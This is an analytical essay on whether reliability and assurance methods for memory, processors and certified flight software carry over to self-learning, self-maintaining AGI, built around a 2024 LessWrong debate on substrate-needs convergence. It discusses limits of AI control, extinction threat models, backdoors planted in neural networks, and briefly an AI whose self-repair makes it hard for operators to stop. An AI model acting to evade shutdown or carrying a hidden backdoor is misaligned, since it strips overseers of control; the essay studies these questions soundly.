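# Do the control methods used for today's software and hardware extend to self-learning, self-maintaining AI?

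## What is being asked, and what an assurance argument assumes

Engineers keep many complicated machines at very low failure rates. Commercial aviation has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, according to *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, and engineers take similar care with memory chips, pacemakers and the data centres behind online services. They mostly use familiar techniques, such as spare parts that take over when a part fails, tests before release, and sensors that catch faults early. They use these techniques to support an argument, often a written one, for why people may trust the result. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a person's, but some writers on AI safety use the term more specifically for machinery that learns continuously and that makes, repairs and controls its own parts. People who accept the argument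 for trusting an aircraft disagree sharply about whether it would also hold for such machinery.

### The 2024 exchange

The disagreement appeared in brief in 2024 on LessWrong, a web forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk. A member had posted a summary of substrate-needs convergence, the claim that selection among the parts of self-sustaining machinery would drive it towards conditions that suit machines and kill organic life. A commenter objected that small errors need not accumulate, since people, though flawed, already run systems that rarely fail. People can work well within their limits and add backups so that errors cancel. Building such protections takes intelligence, the commenter argued, so a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, ought to find control easier.

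Will Petillo wrote the summary, and his answers appear in *All of WillPetillo's Comments + Replies*. The summary has nine steps. He replied that the objection does not affect the early steps, where the only claim is that no controller foresees everything. It targets step five, the claim that an AI would need more control to preserve its values than any system can have. He granted that if step five is false, the conclusion fails too. He then recast the objection as an analogy from human managers to an artificial one. He said the analogy might fail because the artificial manager would be shaping events across the whole world, or because it would not depend on living nature for its own survival. In a further reply, he suspected that the main disagreement was over which failures matter.

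Another answer almost certainly came from Remmelt Ellen, program coordinator of AI Safety Camp, since its definitions match those in his own essay on the subject nearly word for word. Ellen is a committed party here. By his own count he has made more than ten attempts to summarise the arguments of Forrest Landry, who also took part in the thread. The answer conceded the point about engineers and then asked whether three things follow from it:

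- Does the way people manage today's software and hardware correspond to the way a self-learning, self-maintaining system would control its own components?
- Would a system that no longer needed people end up operating in a categorically different way from today's systems?
- Does a low failure rate in relatively static systems, over the short term and for the failures someone has thought of, imply a low total failure rate over the long term, across every combination of failures that could end in human extinction?

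Some arithmetic shows how much the step from short term to long term matters. Suppose a machine ran a chance of one in 16 million of an irreversible failure every day, borrowing the aviation figure as a daily rate. Over a thousand years, or about 365,000 days, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − (1 − 1/16,000,000)^365,000, roughly 2.3 per cent. Aviation survives its accidents and learns from them, which is a large part of how it became safe. Nobody learns from an extinction. (The argument does not need infinite time, Petillo told a reader who suspected that it did.)

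That sum assumes a constant daily rate, which neither side expects. The commenter expects a more intelligent controller to push the rate down. Petillo expresses the dilemma as y = x^a − x^b, leaving aside people who would direct AI to destructive ends. Here y is the impact of AI on the world (positive is good) and x is the AI's capability. The exponent a is how fast the control system's power grows, and b is how fast the surface that needs control grows. If a = 1 and b = 2, the impact is +0.25 at x = 0.5, zero at x = 1, and −2 at x = 2. Someone who measured only up to x = 0.5 would see the benefits rise with every gain in capability. With the exponents swapped, the impact is positive beyond x = 1 and keeps rising. The dispute is over which exponent is larger, and the formula doesn't settle that.

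The two sides also agree on more than they appear to in the thread. Petillo conceded to a commenter called Dakara that an AI-powered robot could put a chair in its place with a reasonably low failure rate. He worries about actions that change the actor or its surroundings, such as learning something that alters the learner, or releasing an invention that shifts a whole economy.

### Control loops

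A control loop is a cycle that senses a state, compares it with a reference and acts to reduce the difference. A household thermostat reads 18 °C, compares that with the 20 °C on its dial and switches the boiler on until the reading reaches 20 °C. The loop corrects for anything that cools the sensor, so nobody has to predict the weather or an open window. It does not correct for problems the sensor cannot detect, so it will hold the room at 20 °C even if the boiler is leaking enough carbon monoxide to kill the people inside.

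Ellen divides the control that an AGI would need into five steps:

1. Detect: take in signals through sensors from the relevant parts of the environment, including the system's own hardware.
2. Model: build a picture of the environment from those signals.
3. Simulate: work out how effects will spread through the modelled environment.
4. Compare: set those effects against reference values that matter for human safety.
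5. Correct: act on the environment to change the effects.

The thermostat does no modelling or simulating, because its designer did that once, in advance. A heating controller that predicts afternoon sun and turns the boiler off at noon goes through all five steps.

Ellen holds that whatever escapes control at one step multiplies with what escapes at the next. If each of the five steps caught 90 per cent of the effects that matter (an invented figure), together they would catch 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent. But this calculation is valid only if the misses are independent, and it covers only one pass through the loop. A later pass may catch an effect that sensor noise hid earlier. Repetition does not help with an effect that no sensor picks up or that has no entry among the reference values, as with the gas in the thermostat's room. Ellen accepts that every method of control is incomplete,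 and his test is whether the control possible exceeds the control necessary. Gaps in an AI's control therefore do not by themselves show that the control is inadequate, since a thermostat has enormous gaps and works well enough in most houses.

### Assurance arguments and their premises

An assurance argument is the reasoning and evidence offered to show that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case is that argument written out in full. Suppose the claim is that a lift in an office block can safely carry eight people, and the evidence is that the brake held when an inspector loaded the lift with the weight of ten. The claim also depends on premises: the cable in the shaft today is the one the inspector tested, the eight passengers will not bring heavy cargo, and the brake will not fail from the same cause as the cable. If one of these premises is false, the claim can lack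 support even if the inspector's work was flawless.

Extending an assurance argument to a new system is sound if all the argument's premises are still true of that system. An argument for one lift may extend to an identical lift next door under the same maintenance. It would not extend to a lift whose cable rewove itself every night, because the cable the inspector tested would no longer exist.

The cases that follow rely mainly on six premises. The list is a working checklist for comparing the cases, and no published engineering standard sets out the premises in this form.

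| Premise | What it assumes | An everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed object | What runs is what someone checked. | An examiner passes one learner driver, and that person, not a cousin, takes the car out. |
| Defined error | There is a reference against which a fault can show up. | A proofreader catches misspellings with a dictionary; no dictionary gives the right ending for a novel. |
| Independent faults | A part and its backup do not fail together from one cause. | In a power cut a torch helps and a second mains lamp does not. |
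| Representative evidence | Tests and records cover the conditions of actual use. | Boots that stayed dry in the shop are untried in a bog. |
| Sound corrector | Whatever detects and repairs faults is itself reliable, and what it corrects does not degrade it. | A dirty mop spreads the dirt from room to room. |
| Timely correction | The repair comes before the harm is irreversible. | A smoke alarm is useless if it sounds after the roof has come down. |

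Much of the thread depends on these premises, though the participants don't name them. Dakara, in a discussion with Petillo, proposed that a superintelligence could build a hundred layers of defence. If one layer went wrong, the other ninety-nine would alert the AI, which would replace it. Dakara argued that evolution does not usually break a hundred things at once. If each layer independently has a one-in-ten chance of failing, the probability that all hundred fail together is one in 10^100. But if the layers share a design, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw that disables them all, the probability of total failure is at least one in a thousand, however many layers of the same design are added. The proposal therefore needs independent faults. It also needs a sound corrector, because the AI must judge the alerts correctly. Human correctors make mistakes too, and one participant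 in the thread gave the example of the door plug that blew out of a Boeing airliner in flight.

The premise of defined error explains why Petillo came to think that the parties had different failures in mind. A machine can fail by no longer working, or by continuing to work while its surroundings become unfit for people. Uptime records, spare servers and automatic restarts address the first kind of failure. A self-maintaining system could have an excellent record of staying in operation and still fail disastrously in the second sense, like the thermostat in the room with the leaking boiler.

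Timing is a weak point even for ordinary AI systems. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* argues that AI systems communicate and decide faster than human institutions do, and concludes that the systems already in place cannot ensure on their own that AI will be safe.

When a premise of an assurance argument fails, the argument no longer shows that the system is safe, but this doesn't show that the system is unsafe. If a landlord fits a new cable without testing it, the inspector's certificate no longer supports the claim about the lift, though the new cable may well be stronger than the old one. The landlord can restore the premise by putting the tested cable back, or he can supply a different argument by testing the new cable or fitting a brake that holds the lift even if the cable fails. Similarly, in the 2024 exchange, if the answers to all three questions favoured Ellen, the record of aviation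 would give no assurance about AGI, but the claim that AGI must end in catastrophe would still need its own argument. The commenter's point is limited too, because engineers' long history of finding new arguments when old ones failed is a reason for some optimism but is not itself one of those arguments.

### Learning, self-repair and independence from people

A machine can be self-learning without being self-maintaining, and vice versa. A spam filter that adjusts to the mail its owner marks as junk learns in service, meaning that its behaviour keeps changing because of the data it receives, but it cannot repair the hardware it runs on. A self-sealing tyre closes a nail hole but does not learn, and a solar-powered buoy may run unattended for years without learning or repairing itself. Calling a machine self-maintaining is not very informative unless one also states what people still supply,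 which for the tyre is the sealant and eventually a replacement tyre.

The properties weaken different premises. Learning in service directly undermines the premise that the object stays fixed, and it can take a system outside the conditions its tests covered. Self-repair changes the hardware that someone checked and makes the argument depend more on the corrector. Independence from people removes the outsider who might notice what the machine's own sensors miss, or step in before the damage is permanent.

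Ellen's definition of AGI requires all three. He defines AGI as self-sufficient learning machinery: connected artificial components that adjust their own configurations to reach outcomes across many domains, and that need no further contact with humans to operate and maintain themselves. Maintenance requires production, since every physical part wears out and something must make its replacement. The definition therefore covers mines, chemical plants and chip factories. A fully automated economy counts as an AGI, but a chatbot running on servers that people build and repair does not, however capable it is.

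Petillo uses the term in the same way and calls his definitions somewhat nonstandard. He treats superintelligence as less central and includes it mainly to answer objections in their strongest form. This matters because the commenter's argument is about intelligence. Dakara observed that a program could solve the hardest open problems in mathematics through the same interface as today's ChatGPT, and so count as superintelligent, without any self-modifying machinery. People would still run the power station and change the disks. It could be true both that greater intelligence makes such a system easier to keep safe and that self-sufficient machinery cannot be controlled, so a good argument for one claim does not affect the other.

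Any answer also has to state who does the controlling. People sense and act when they monitor an AI, correct it or switch it off, but part of the AI does this when the AI keeps its own components in line with its goals. Petillo therefore separates the environment, the AI and the AI's control system. His summary asks whether an AI that starts out with acceptable goals could keep its own components in line with them. He assumes acceptable goals because he thinks an AI without them would probably kill everyone for other reasons.

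How well a system controls its own parts is poor evidence of how well people can control the system, and the reverse is also true. An AI that replaces every failed server within seconds controls its components very well, but that makes it harder for an operator to stop it by pulling out servers. A machine with a reliable off switch may control its own parts badly and still do little harm, provided that someone reaches the switch in time.

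## Error correction in memory and processors

Memory chips are the strongest example for the optimistic side of the 2024 exchange. A stored bit, a single 0 or 1, occasionally flips when a charged particle strikes the chip or a cell leaks charge. Engineers cannot prevent every flip, so they store a few extra bits alongside the data, and a small circuit uses these to find the flipped bit and change it back.

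### Locating a flipped bit

Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, published the best-known scheme of this kind in 1950. His (7,4) code stores four bits of data in seven positions. The data go in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. Positions 1, 2 and 4 hold parity bits, which the circuit sets so that each of these groups contains an even number of 1s:

- Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
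- Check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

For the data 1011, position 3 holds 1, position 5 holds 0, and positions 6 and 7 hold 1. Positions 3, 5 and 7 contain two 1s, so position 1 must be 0. Positions 3, 6 and 7 contain three 1s, so position 2 must be 1. Positions 5, 6 and 7 contain two 1s, so position 4 must be 0. The stored word is 0110011.

If the bit at position 6 flips, the word becomes 0110001. Check 1 still covers an even number of 1s, but check 2 now covers three and check 4 covers one, so both fail. Adding the numbers of the failed checks gives 2 + 4 = 6, the position of the flipped bit. This works because each position belongs to a different combination of groups, so each single-bit flip makes a different combination of checks fail.

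The code cannot correct two flips. If positions 3 and 6 both flip, the word becomes 0100001. Checks 1 and 4 fail, and their numbers add up to 5, so the circuit flips the correct bit at position 5 and reads out 0101 instead of 1011. All three checks now pass, so the circuit has added a third error and can no longer detect any of them. An eighth bit, which makes the total number of 1s even, allows the circuit to detect a double flip. After two flips the total is still even but some checks fail, so the circuit can report an uncorrectable error instead of flipping a third bit. Server memory commonly uses a wider version of this code, with eight check bits for every 64 bits of data.

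The premise of defined error holds fully here, since an error is any difference between what the processor wrote and what it later reads. The circuit protects all data equally well, whatever they mean, including the code of a computer virus.

### Voting among unreliable parts

A parity code protects data that sit still. A processor produces new data, so there is no stored original to compare them with, and designers of critical systems often run the same calculation on three units and take the majority answer. If each unit is right with probability R, the majority is right with probability 3R² − 2R³. That is the chance that all three are right, R³, plus the chance that exactly two are, 3R²(1 − R). For R = 0.99 the result is about 0.9997, so failures drop from one in 100 to about three in 10,000. (Voting makes bad units worse: R = 0.4 gives 0.352.)

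The formula assumes a perfect voter and independent faults. Suppose instead that 5 per cent of each unit's failures come from a cause that disables every unit at once, such as a power surge. A unit that fails 1 per cent of the time has a 0.05 per cent chance of failing along with the others and a 0.95 per cent chance of failing alone.

| Arrangement | Failures per million from independent faults | Failures per million from the shared cause | Shared cause as a share of the total |
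|---|---|---|---|
| Three units, each failing 1% of the time | 269 | 500 | 65% |
| Five units, each failing 1% of the time | 8 | 500 | 98% |
| Three units, each failing 0.1% of the time | 3 | 50 | 95% |

Adding two more units almost eliminates independent failures but does not reduce shared ones. More reliable units reduce both, because the example assumes that shared causes account for a fixed 5 per cent of each unit's failures. Identical copies of a program share every design mistake, so voting helps much less with software than with hardware.

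Real voters can fail too. John von Neumann worked out the consequences for circuits in 1956, in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. If three independent signals are each wrong with probability η, and the voter that combines them errs with probability ε, the output is wrong with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³). If ε is 0.01 and the signals start out wrong 10 per cent of the time, one round of voting lowers the error to 3.7 per cent, a second lowers it to 1.4 per cent, and further rounds settle at about 1.03 per cent. If ε is 0.2, the error rises from 10 per cent to 22, then 27, and eventually approaches 50, where the signal carries no information. Repeated voting can keep the error from approaching 50 per cent only if ε is below 1/6.

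A single voter's output can never be more reliable than the voter. Von Neumann therefore carried each signal on a bundle of wires and took the state of most of the wires as its value. As long as the gates in his design fail less than about 1 per cent of the time, a designer can make the chance of a wrong result as small as desired by widening the bundles, which may mean thousands of wires for one signal. The checkers can therefore work without perfect checkers above them, provided they are reliable enough, fail independently, and serve a circuit whose diagram defines the right answer.

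### Processors that compute wrong answers silently

Ordinary data centres don't run every calculation three times, because it would cost too much. Most software is instead written on the assumption that a processor either computes correctly or visibly stops. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) uses data from Google's machines to show that this assumption is false. About 5,000 chips in every million have manufacturing defects that the factory tests missed, while the industry expects 100 to 500. About 1,000 in every million cause silent data corruption, where a program finishes normally but its output is wrong. Across 11 computing platforms, this rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million, and newer generations were not clearly better.

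Google buys these chips and would gain if manufacturers tested them more thoroughly, but its estimate agrees with Meta's. VentureBeat's *How Meta detects and mitigates silent errors* gives Meta's rate as one device in a thousand. It also describes a case where a simple calculation in a database wrongly returned 0, which caused rows to go missing and the company to lose data. A parity code in the memory would not have helped, because the 0 was already wrong before it was stored.

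A defect rate of one chip in a thousand becomes a problem when a job needs many chips. If 10,000 chips work together and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being defective, ten will be defective on average, and the chance that none is defective is about one in 22,000. Errors on a defective chip are not rare either. Mitra and colleagues measured a median of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking on processors known to be defective, or roughly one every seven weeks. They measured a slightly higher rate on defective AI accelerators running real training jobs.

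Finding the bad chips takes several methods. For one widely used type of server at Google, a few days of testing before a machine began work found 12 per cent of the defective machines. Tests on idle or withdrawn machines found 29 per cent, and checks that engineers had built into important software found 10 per cent. Analysing crash records found the largest share, 49 per cent. Google suspects a processor core if at least 80 per cent of a machine's operating-system crashes fall on it, and there are at least five of them in 30 days in at least three different parts of the code. A software bug would tend to crash in the same place on any core, while a physical defect disrupts whatever runs on the one core that has it. More than 70 per cent of the cores that this rule picked out did corrupt data silently.

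Meta tests its machines for silent errors both while they are out of service for other reasons and with short tests run alongside live work, and it recommended using both methods across a large fleet (Meta, 2022). Meta (2025) still said that detecting silent errors requires extensive engineering and costly telemetry to trace bad data back to a device.

For processors, the premise of representative evidence is the weak one. Factory tests last minutes, but a defect may show only at a certain voltage, temperature and sequence of instructions. When Google sent selected chips back for analysis, the manufacturers could not reproduce any fault in 36 per cent of them. Another 29 per cent failed tests they had previously passed, so they had degraded after leaving the factory. The premise of timely correction is also weaker, because billions of clock cycles can pass between an error and its first visible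 symptom. Data centres still work because engineers keep looking for bad chips and replacing them. Much of this work is human diagnosis, and Mitra and colleagues report that experts can take several months to prove a chip defective.

### Faults during AI training

Training a large language model occupies thousands of chips for weeks with a single calculation, and every step builds on the last. Google's Gemini team estimated that silent corruption could affect training every one to two weeks. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained models on machines that a cloud company had withdrawn for silent errors, and on healthy machines for comparison. Most of the disturbances were small, but some models settled on different final weights (the numbers a model learns), and in some runs the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training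 text, suddenly jumped.

In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately flipped bits in two small models, of 135 million and 124 million parameters, to find out which errors last. In 1 per cent of the training steps, they flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 values. Errors in the parts that carry content through the model caused large jumps in the loss, but later training mostly repaired the damage. Errors in the "queries" and "keys", the values that determine which earlier words the model attends to, barely changed the loss at first but left the largest damage at the end. An engineer who watched only for jumps in the loss would therefore miss the more harmful errors.

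Their remedy calculates the queries and keys twice and compares short fingerprints of the results. For most other errors in the model's forward calculation, it compares values from each group of chips with the median of the other groups. A third measure protects the gradients, the numbers that determine how each weight should change. Small gradients are vulnerable because, in the usual 16-bit format, flipping one particular bit of a gradient of about 0.001 multiplies it by 256. If the software first scales the gradient up by 256, that bit is already a 1, and the same flip divides the value by 256, which does little harm. On models of about 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, the whole scheme kept training close to a fault-free run and added 1.65 to 6.76 per cent to the running time.

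Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) used a simpler repair on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*. When an update to the weights looks harmful, the software discards it and computes that training step again. Actions that affect the world outside a computer are seldom this easy to undo.

These results favour the optimists, since low-overhead protection works once somebody knows where the damage arises. But none of the test models is close in size to a leading commercial one, and Xia and colleagues tested only momentary faults. Their method of calculating everything twice relies on a fault not affecting both runs in the same way, and a defective chip, which keeps making errors, could do exactly that. Mitra and colleagues consider this less of a problem than it appears, because a complex chip's internal state differs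 between runs.

The experiments also show that an error is harder to define exactly in a trained model than in a calculation. A multiplication is wrong if a healthy chip would have given a different number, but a trained model has no single correct set of weights, and two fault-free runs of the same training give slightly different results. Xia and colleagues therefore counted a change in the final loss as notable only if it exceeded the largest gap between fault-free runs. None of the researchers measured whether a corrupted model behaved less safely.

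### Ellen's and Landry's argument about higher levels

Ellen accepted in the 2024 exchange that engineers can correct bit errors with high confidence. He then asked how completely anyone could define and correct errors in a server's software, in a large neural network running on that server, and in an entire automated economy. In earlier writing, based on Landry's work, he had argued that each level brings new problems. Engineers can fix a flipped bit using spare copies and detect a garbled network message using a checksum. A malicious program passes the checksum test, so defenders compare programs with a list of known viruses, which is a much poorer reference than a copy of the data.

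Ellen's main example at the level of neural networks is a backdoor, a hidden flaw that an attacker plants during training to make the model misbehave on a chosen input. Every bit of such a model can be exactly as its owner saved it, so error-correcting memory would preserve the backdoor along with everything else. Economic effects may have no reference to be checked against. A factory's emissions, for example, can be checked against a legal limit only if somebody has set one for that substance and measures it.

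The point about references seems right to me, and it doesn't depend on anything exotic about AGI. The claim that correction must fail at higher levels is weaker. Checks at one level can catch faults from another, as when Google's application software exposed defective chips. People also manage many things without an exact reference. A doctor can recognise pneumonia without being able to specify the ideal state of every cell in the patient.

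Ellen next argues that tracking the effects of one piece of code takes several other pieces, which have effects of their own, so no machine can track all the effects of its own parts. This is plausible if the effects include everything down to the heat from each transistor. But a checker that looks for one defined fault can be much smaller than what it checks. Memory, for example, uses eight check bits for 64 bits of data. Von Neumann's result also shows that checking can work even when the checkers themselves are faulty. The objection therefore applies only to harmful effects that nobody has defined.

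An AI also needs many clock cycles to inspect a newly learned part of itself, and Ellen argues that the part's effects may spread beyond reach in the meantime. He adds that the AI cannot pause everything, because the inspector is part of the same machine, and that the new part has to run alongside the other parts before anyone can see what it does. An engineer would run the new part on an isolated machine first. That helps to the extent that the isolated machine resembles the real surroundings, so it again depends on the premise that the evidence is representative.

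### What faithful copying achieves

A commenter on one of Ellen's essays thought good design could avoid these difficulties. The commenter argued that an AI with the right goals would, before acting on the world, design a sturdier successor with enough error-correcting code that its instances would be "corrupted approximately 0 times until heat death". Ellen replied that the commenter was "attributing a magical quality to error correction code".

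For stored files, the commenter's claim is more plausible than it sounds. Suppose a machine keeps 40 copies of a file, each with a checksum that reveals damage, and every night replaces any damaged copy from an intact one. Suppose also that each copy has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of damage per day, which is far worse than real storage. The machine loses the file only if all 40 copies fail on the same day, which has a chance of one in 10^120. Over 10^100 years, a common figure for the heat death of the universe, the total chance of loss is still below one in 10^17. As with Dakara's hundred layers, the real limit is a shared cause of failure. If an event with a daily chance of one in a billion destroys every copy, the file will last about 2.7 million years on average.

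A learning system poses a different problem, because learning and faults both make the running program differ from the stored copy. Restoring the copy erases what the system has learned, while accepting every difference leaves the faults uncorrected. Carl Shulman had defended error-correcting codes for self-replicating space probes. In a discussion with Ellen, he proposed that the original program, which the codes would preserve for eons, could evaluate later changes. He conceded that the codes do not cover every change that learning might produce, though he thought other factors might keep a learning system stable in its "good or terrible properties".

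A machine can have a fixed part that does the checking and another part that learns, so Ellen is wrong to regard a probe that both adapts and checks itself against an original as a contradiction. Landry raised better objections to Shulman's probes, which were to spread as fast as possible and only later turn to producing welfare. He argued that the probes might fail to detect when to switch, and that a short stored instruction might be too vague to govern everything else the machine had become. He also doubted that the instruction would survive that long, but redundant copies are a good answer to this last objection.

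The commenter's side therefore has a sound argument that a machine could preserve its code, and any goals written in a separate file, for an extremely long time. But if the goals are spread through weights that keep changing, there is no such file to preserve. Even a perfectly preserved goal may have been bad from the start, and every repair would then restore it. Ellen and Landry are right that error-correcting codes cannot determine whether the original was safe, but that does not rule out other methods of doing so.

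## Certified flight software

Error-correcting memory preserves a program as written, including any mistakes. On an airliner such a mistake could kill everyone aboard, so before the aircraft carries passengers, the manufacturer has to convince a regulator, in the United States the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that the software is fit for use. The usual target for a function whose failure would be catastrophic is at most one such failure in a billion flight hours. No practical test can show that a program is this reliable, so the case for trusting it depends mostly on how people wrote it, checked it and controlled every later change.

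### How engineers justify a program

Most manufacturers follow DO-178C, a standard that the American aviation body RTCA published in 2011. An example of flight software is the software for ground spoilers, the panels on top of the wing that rise after touchdown and reduce lift so that the aircraft's weight settles on its wheels and the brakes can grip.

Safety engineers start with the worst effect a failure could have. Spoilers that rose just after take-off could make the aircraft crash, so that failure is classified as catastrophic. The classification sets a target for the function. It also sets the assurance level of the software, unless another protection in the design justifies a lower one.

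| Worst effect of a failure | Target for the function, per flight hour | Software level | What tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A | Every statement, both outcomes of every decision, and the separate effect of each condition |
| Hazardous: a few deaths or serious injuries | 10⁻⁷ | B | Every statement and both outcomes of every decision |
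| Major: injuries, or a much heavier workload for the crew | 10⁻⁵ | C | Every statement |
| Minor: slight inconvenience | 10⁻³ | D | No set amount |
| None | None | E | No set amount |

Level A software has to meet 71 objectives. For 30 of them, someone other than the person who did the work must check it.

The team then writes broad requirements and detailed ones. A broad requirement might be that the spoilers rise only when the pilot has armed them and the aircraft is on the ground. A detailed one would define "on the ground", for instance as both main landing-gear legs carrying weight or the wheels spinning faster than 72 knots. Each detailed requirement must trace back to a broad one, each piece of code to a detailed requirement, and each requirement forward to its tests. If a line of code traces to no requirement, the team has to remove it or explain it.

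Next the engineers run the tests and measure how much of the code they exercised, which is called structural coverage. The spoiler rule has three conditions and therefore eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough for Level A:

| Test | Armed | Weight on both legs | Wheels spinning fast | Spoilers should rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
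| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the arming, tests 1 and 3 only in the weight, and tests 3 and 4 only in the wheel speed, so each condition changes the result by itself. A program that left out the wheel-speed condition would pass the first three tests and fail the fourth.

The requirements, code, tests and compiler are all under configuration control. Each item has a version number, so anyone can rebuild the same program years later and confirm that the aircraft carries the version that passed. If the manufacturer lowers the threshold from 72 knots to 60, engineers work out what the change could affect and repeat every test whose result might now differ. The old evidence for the other parts still counts, but only because the team can show that those parts haven't changed.

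All of this checks the code against its requirements, and the requirements can be wrong. In 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320, which used much the same rule for its spoilers, landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. It touched down on one leg of its landing gear, and its wheels skidded on the water instead of spinning up. The computers kept the spoilers down for about nine seconds, as the rule required, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. Two people died. The premise of defined error holds well for flight software if an error means a departure from the specification, but less well if it means anything that endangers the aircraft.

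### Why the target does not apply to software

Regulators derived the figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour from a rough calculation. Airliners had once suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of those. Regulators reasoned that a new design should do no worse, which allows 10⁻⁷ serious accidents per hour from all its systems together. They assumed, without counting, that there were about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, so each may occur at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

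This target works for physical parts because engineers know how often they break. If two separate computers each have a one-in-100,000 chance of breaking down in a given hour, and they fail independently, the chance that both break down in that hour is 10⁻¹⁰. But software does not wear out. Its mistakes are there from the first day, and a mistake shared by both computers can make them fail together, so their chances of failure can't simply be multiplied. The safety calculation therefore covers the hardware, while the assurance level sets how rigorously people must look for mistakes in the software. Software can meet Level A without anyone having measured a failure rate of 10⁻⁹.

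DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting a program's reliability from records of its development. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the reason: the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". IEC 61508, a general standard for industrial safety systems, calls for statistical testing even at the highest safety level, though its writers recognise that such tests can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability.

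### The limits of testing

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a program fails less than 10⁻⁹ times per hour would take about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or some 340,000 years for a single copy. This assumes a constant failure rate of λ per hour, which makes the chance of running for T hours without failing e^(−λT). The test must be long enough that a program with a rate of 10⁻⁹ would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing, and setting e^(−λT) to 0.05 gives T = 3.0 / 10⁻⁹ hours. Ten copies that each ran for a year without failing would show, with the same confidence, only that the rate is below about 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

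In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a similar case, in which the probability of failure could be at most 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. They found that a statistically sound test would take 342 years, even with 10,000 copies of the software running at once.

A team can also fix each fault as it appears, so the program improves during the test. Butler and Finelli examined this approach with data from six programs in an earlier experiment. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to about 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the team would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last bug alone would take about another 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, this figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The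 bugs left after each fix are harder to trigger, so this approach improves a poor program quickly but a very good one hardly at all.

These calculations assume that the failure rate stays constant. Butler and Finelli note that if it varied over time, testers would have to estimate it separately for each moment of interest, which would take even longer. The failure rate of a program that learns in service does vary over time, and it may also depend on what the program has learned.

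Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise concludes that only "relatively modest" reliability can be claimed on scientific grounds. Manufacturers base the rest of their case for 10⁻⁹ on the DO-178C records, simple designs, backups that work differently, and experience in service. Simplicity matters because, according to Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation*, engineers can analyse reliability accurately only if few components interact and their failures affect each other in simple ways.

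Experience in service can support a lower failure rate than testing can, but only after years of flying. A fleet of 5,000 identical aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 200 years to accumulate 3 billion hours. After 20 years without a failure, its record would support a failure rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour, provided the software had stayed the same and the flying had been typical.

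Nearly all of this evidence is about one version of the code. The tracing, test results and coverage measurements describe a particular program, and hours in service count fully only for the program that flew them. A simple design and a separate backup survive a change better, as long as the change doesn't reach them. Ellen made a similar point in the 2024 exchange when he agreed that backups work well in aeronautics but added that aircraft code does not change constantly. DO-178C does allow change, at the price of renewed analysis and tests. For a program that rewrote itself every minute, somebody or something would have to do that work every minute. (Some aircraft controllers do adapt in flight, within limits.)

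### Programs written separately

N-version programming is meant to catch the design mistakes that identical copies of a program share. Separate teams write N programs from the same specification, and a voter takes the majority answer. Suppose each of three versions fails on one input in a million. If the failures are independent, two versions fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli calculate that this system, processing one input a second, would have about a one in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. Without independence, that chance could be anything from zero to about one in a hundred.

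*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a direct test of the assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them.

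They then ran every program on a million random cases and compared its 241 results per case with those of another program that had already been through several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But on some cases eight programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently, at the average failure rate of 0.0007, the chance of even one such coincidence in a million tests would have been less than one in a trillion.

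The researchers found a clue to the cause in a questionnaire, where the programmers gave very similar answers about which parts of the problem had been hardest. People who never speak to each other can still make mistakes on the same difficult cases. The mistakes may be different, since two unrelated faults can both cause failures on the same input.

The experiment refuted the assumption that these programs fail independently, but voting among them still reduced failures. Knight and Leveson report in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that three voted versions had an average failure rate of 0.00004, about 17 times lower than that of a single version. Independent failures would have given a rate of about 0.0000015, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of more than 20.

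The reply was part of a bitter dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), the leading proponent of the technique, and several former students argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom exercise. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes the method as including rules to isolate the teams and requirements to make their work differ. Knight and Leveson answered that they had followed his own earlier definition, and that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They admitted that the comparison might be unfair, because one UCLA experiment may have used deliberately difficult inputs. They also pointed to a NASA-led study of 20 versions, developed by a method close to the one the critics favoured. That study, which one of the critics had worked on, also rejected the hypothesis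 that versions fail independently.

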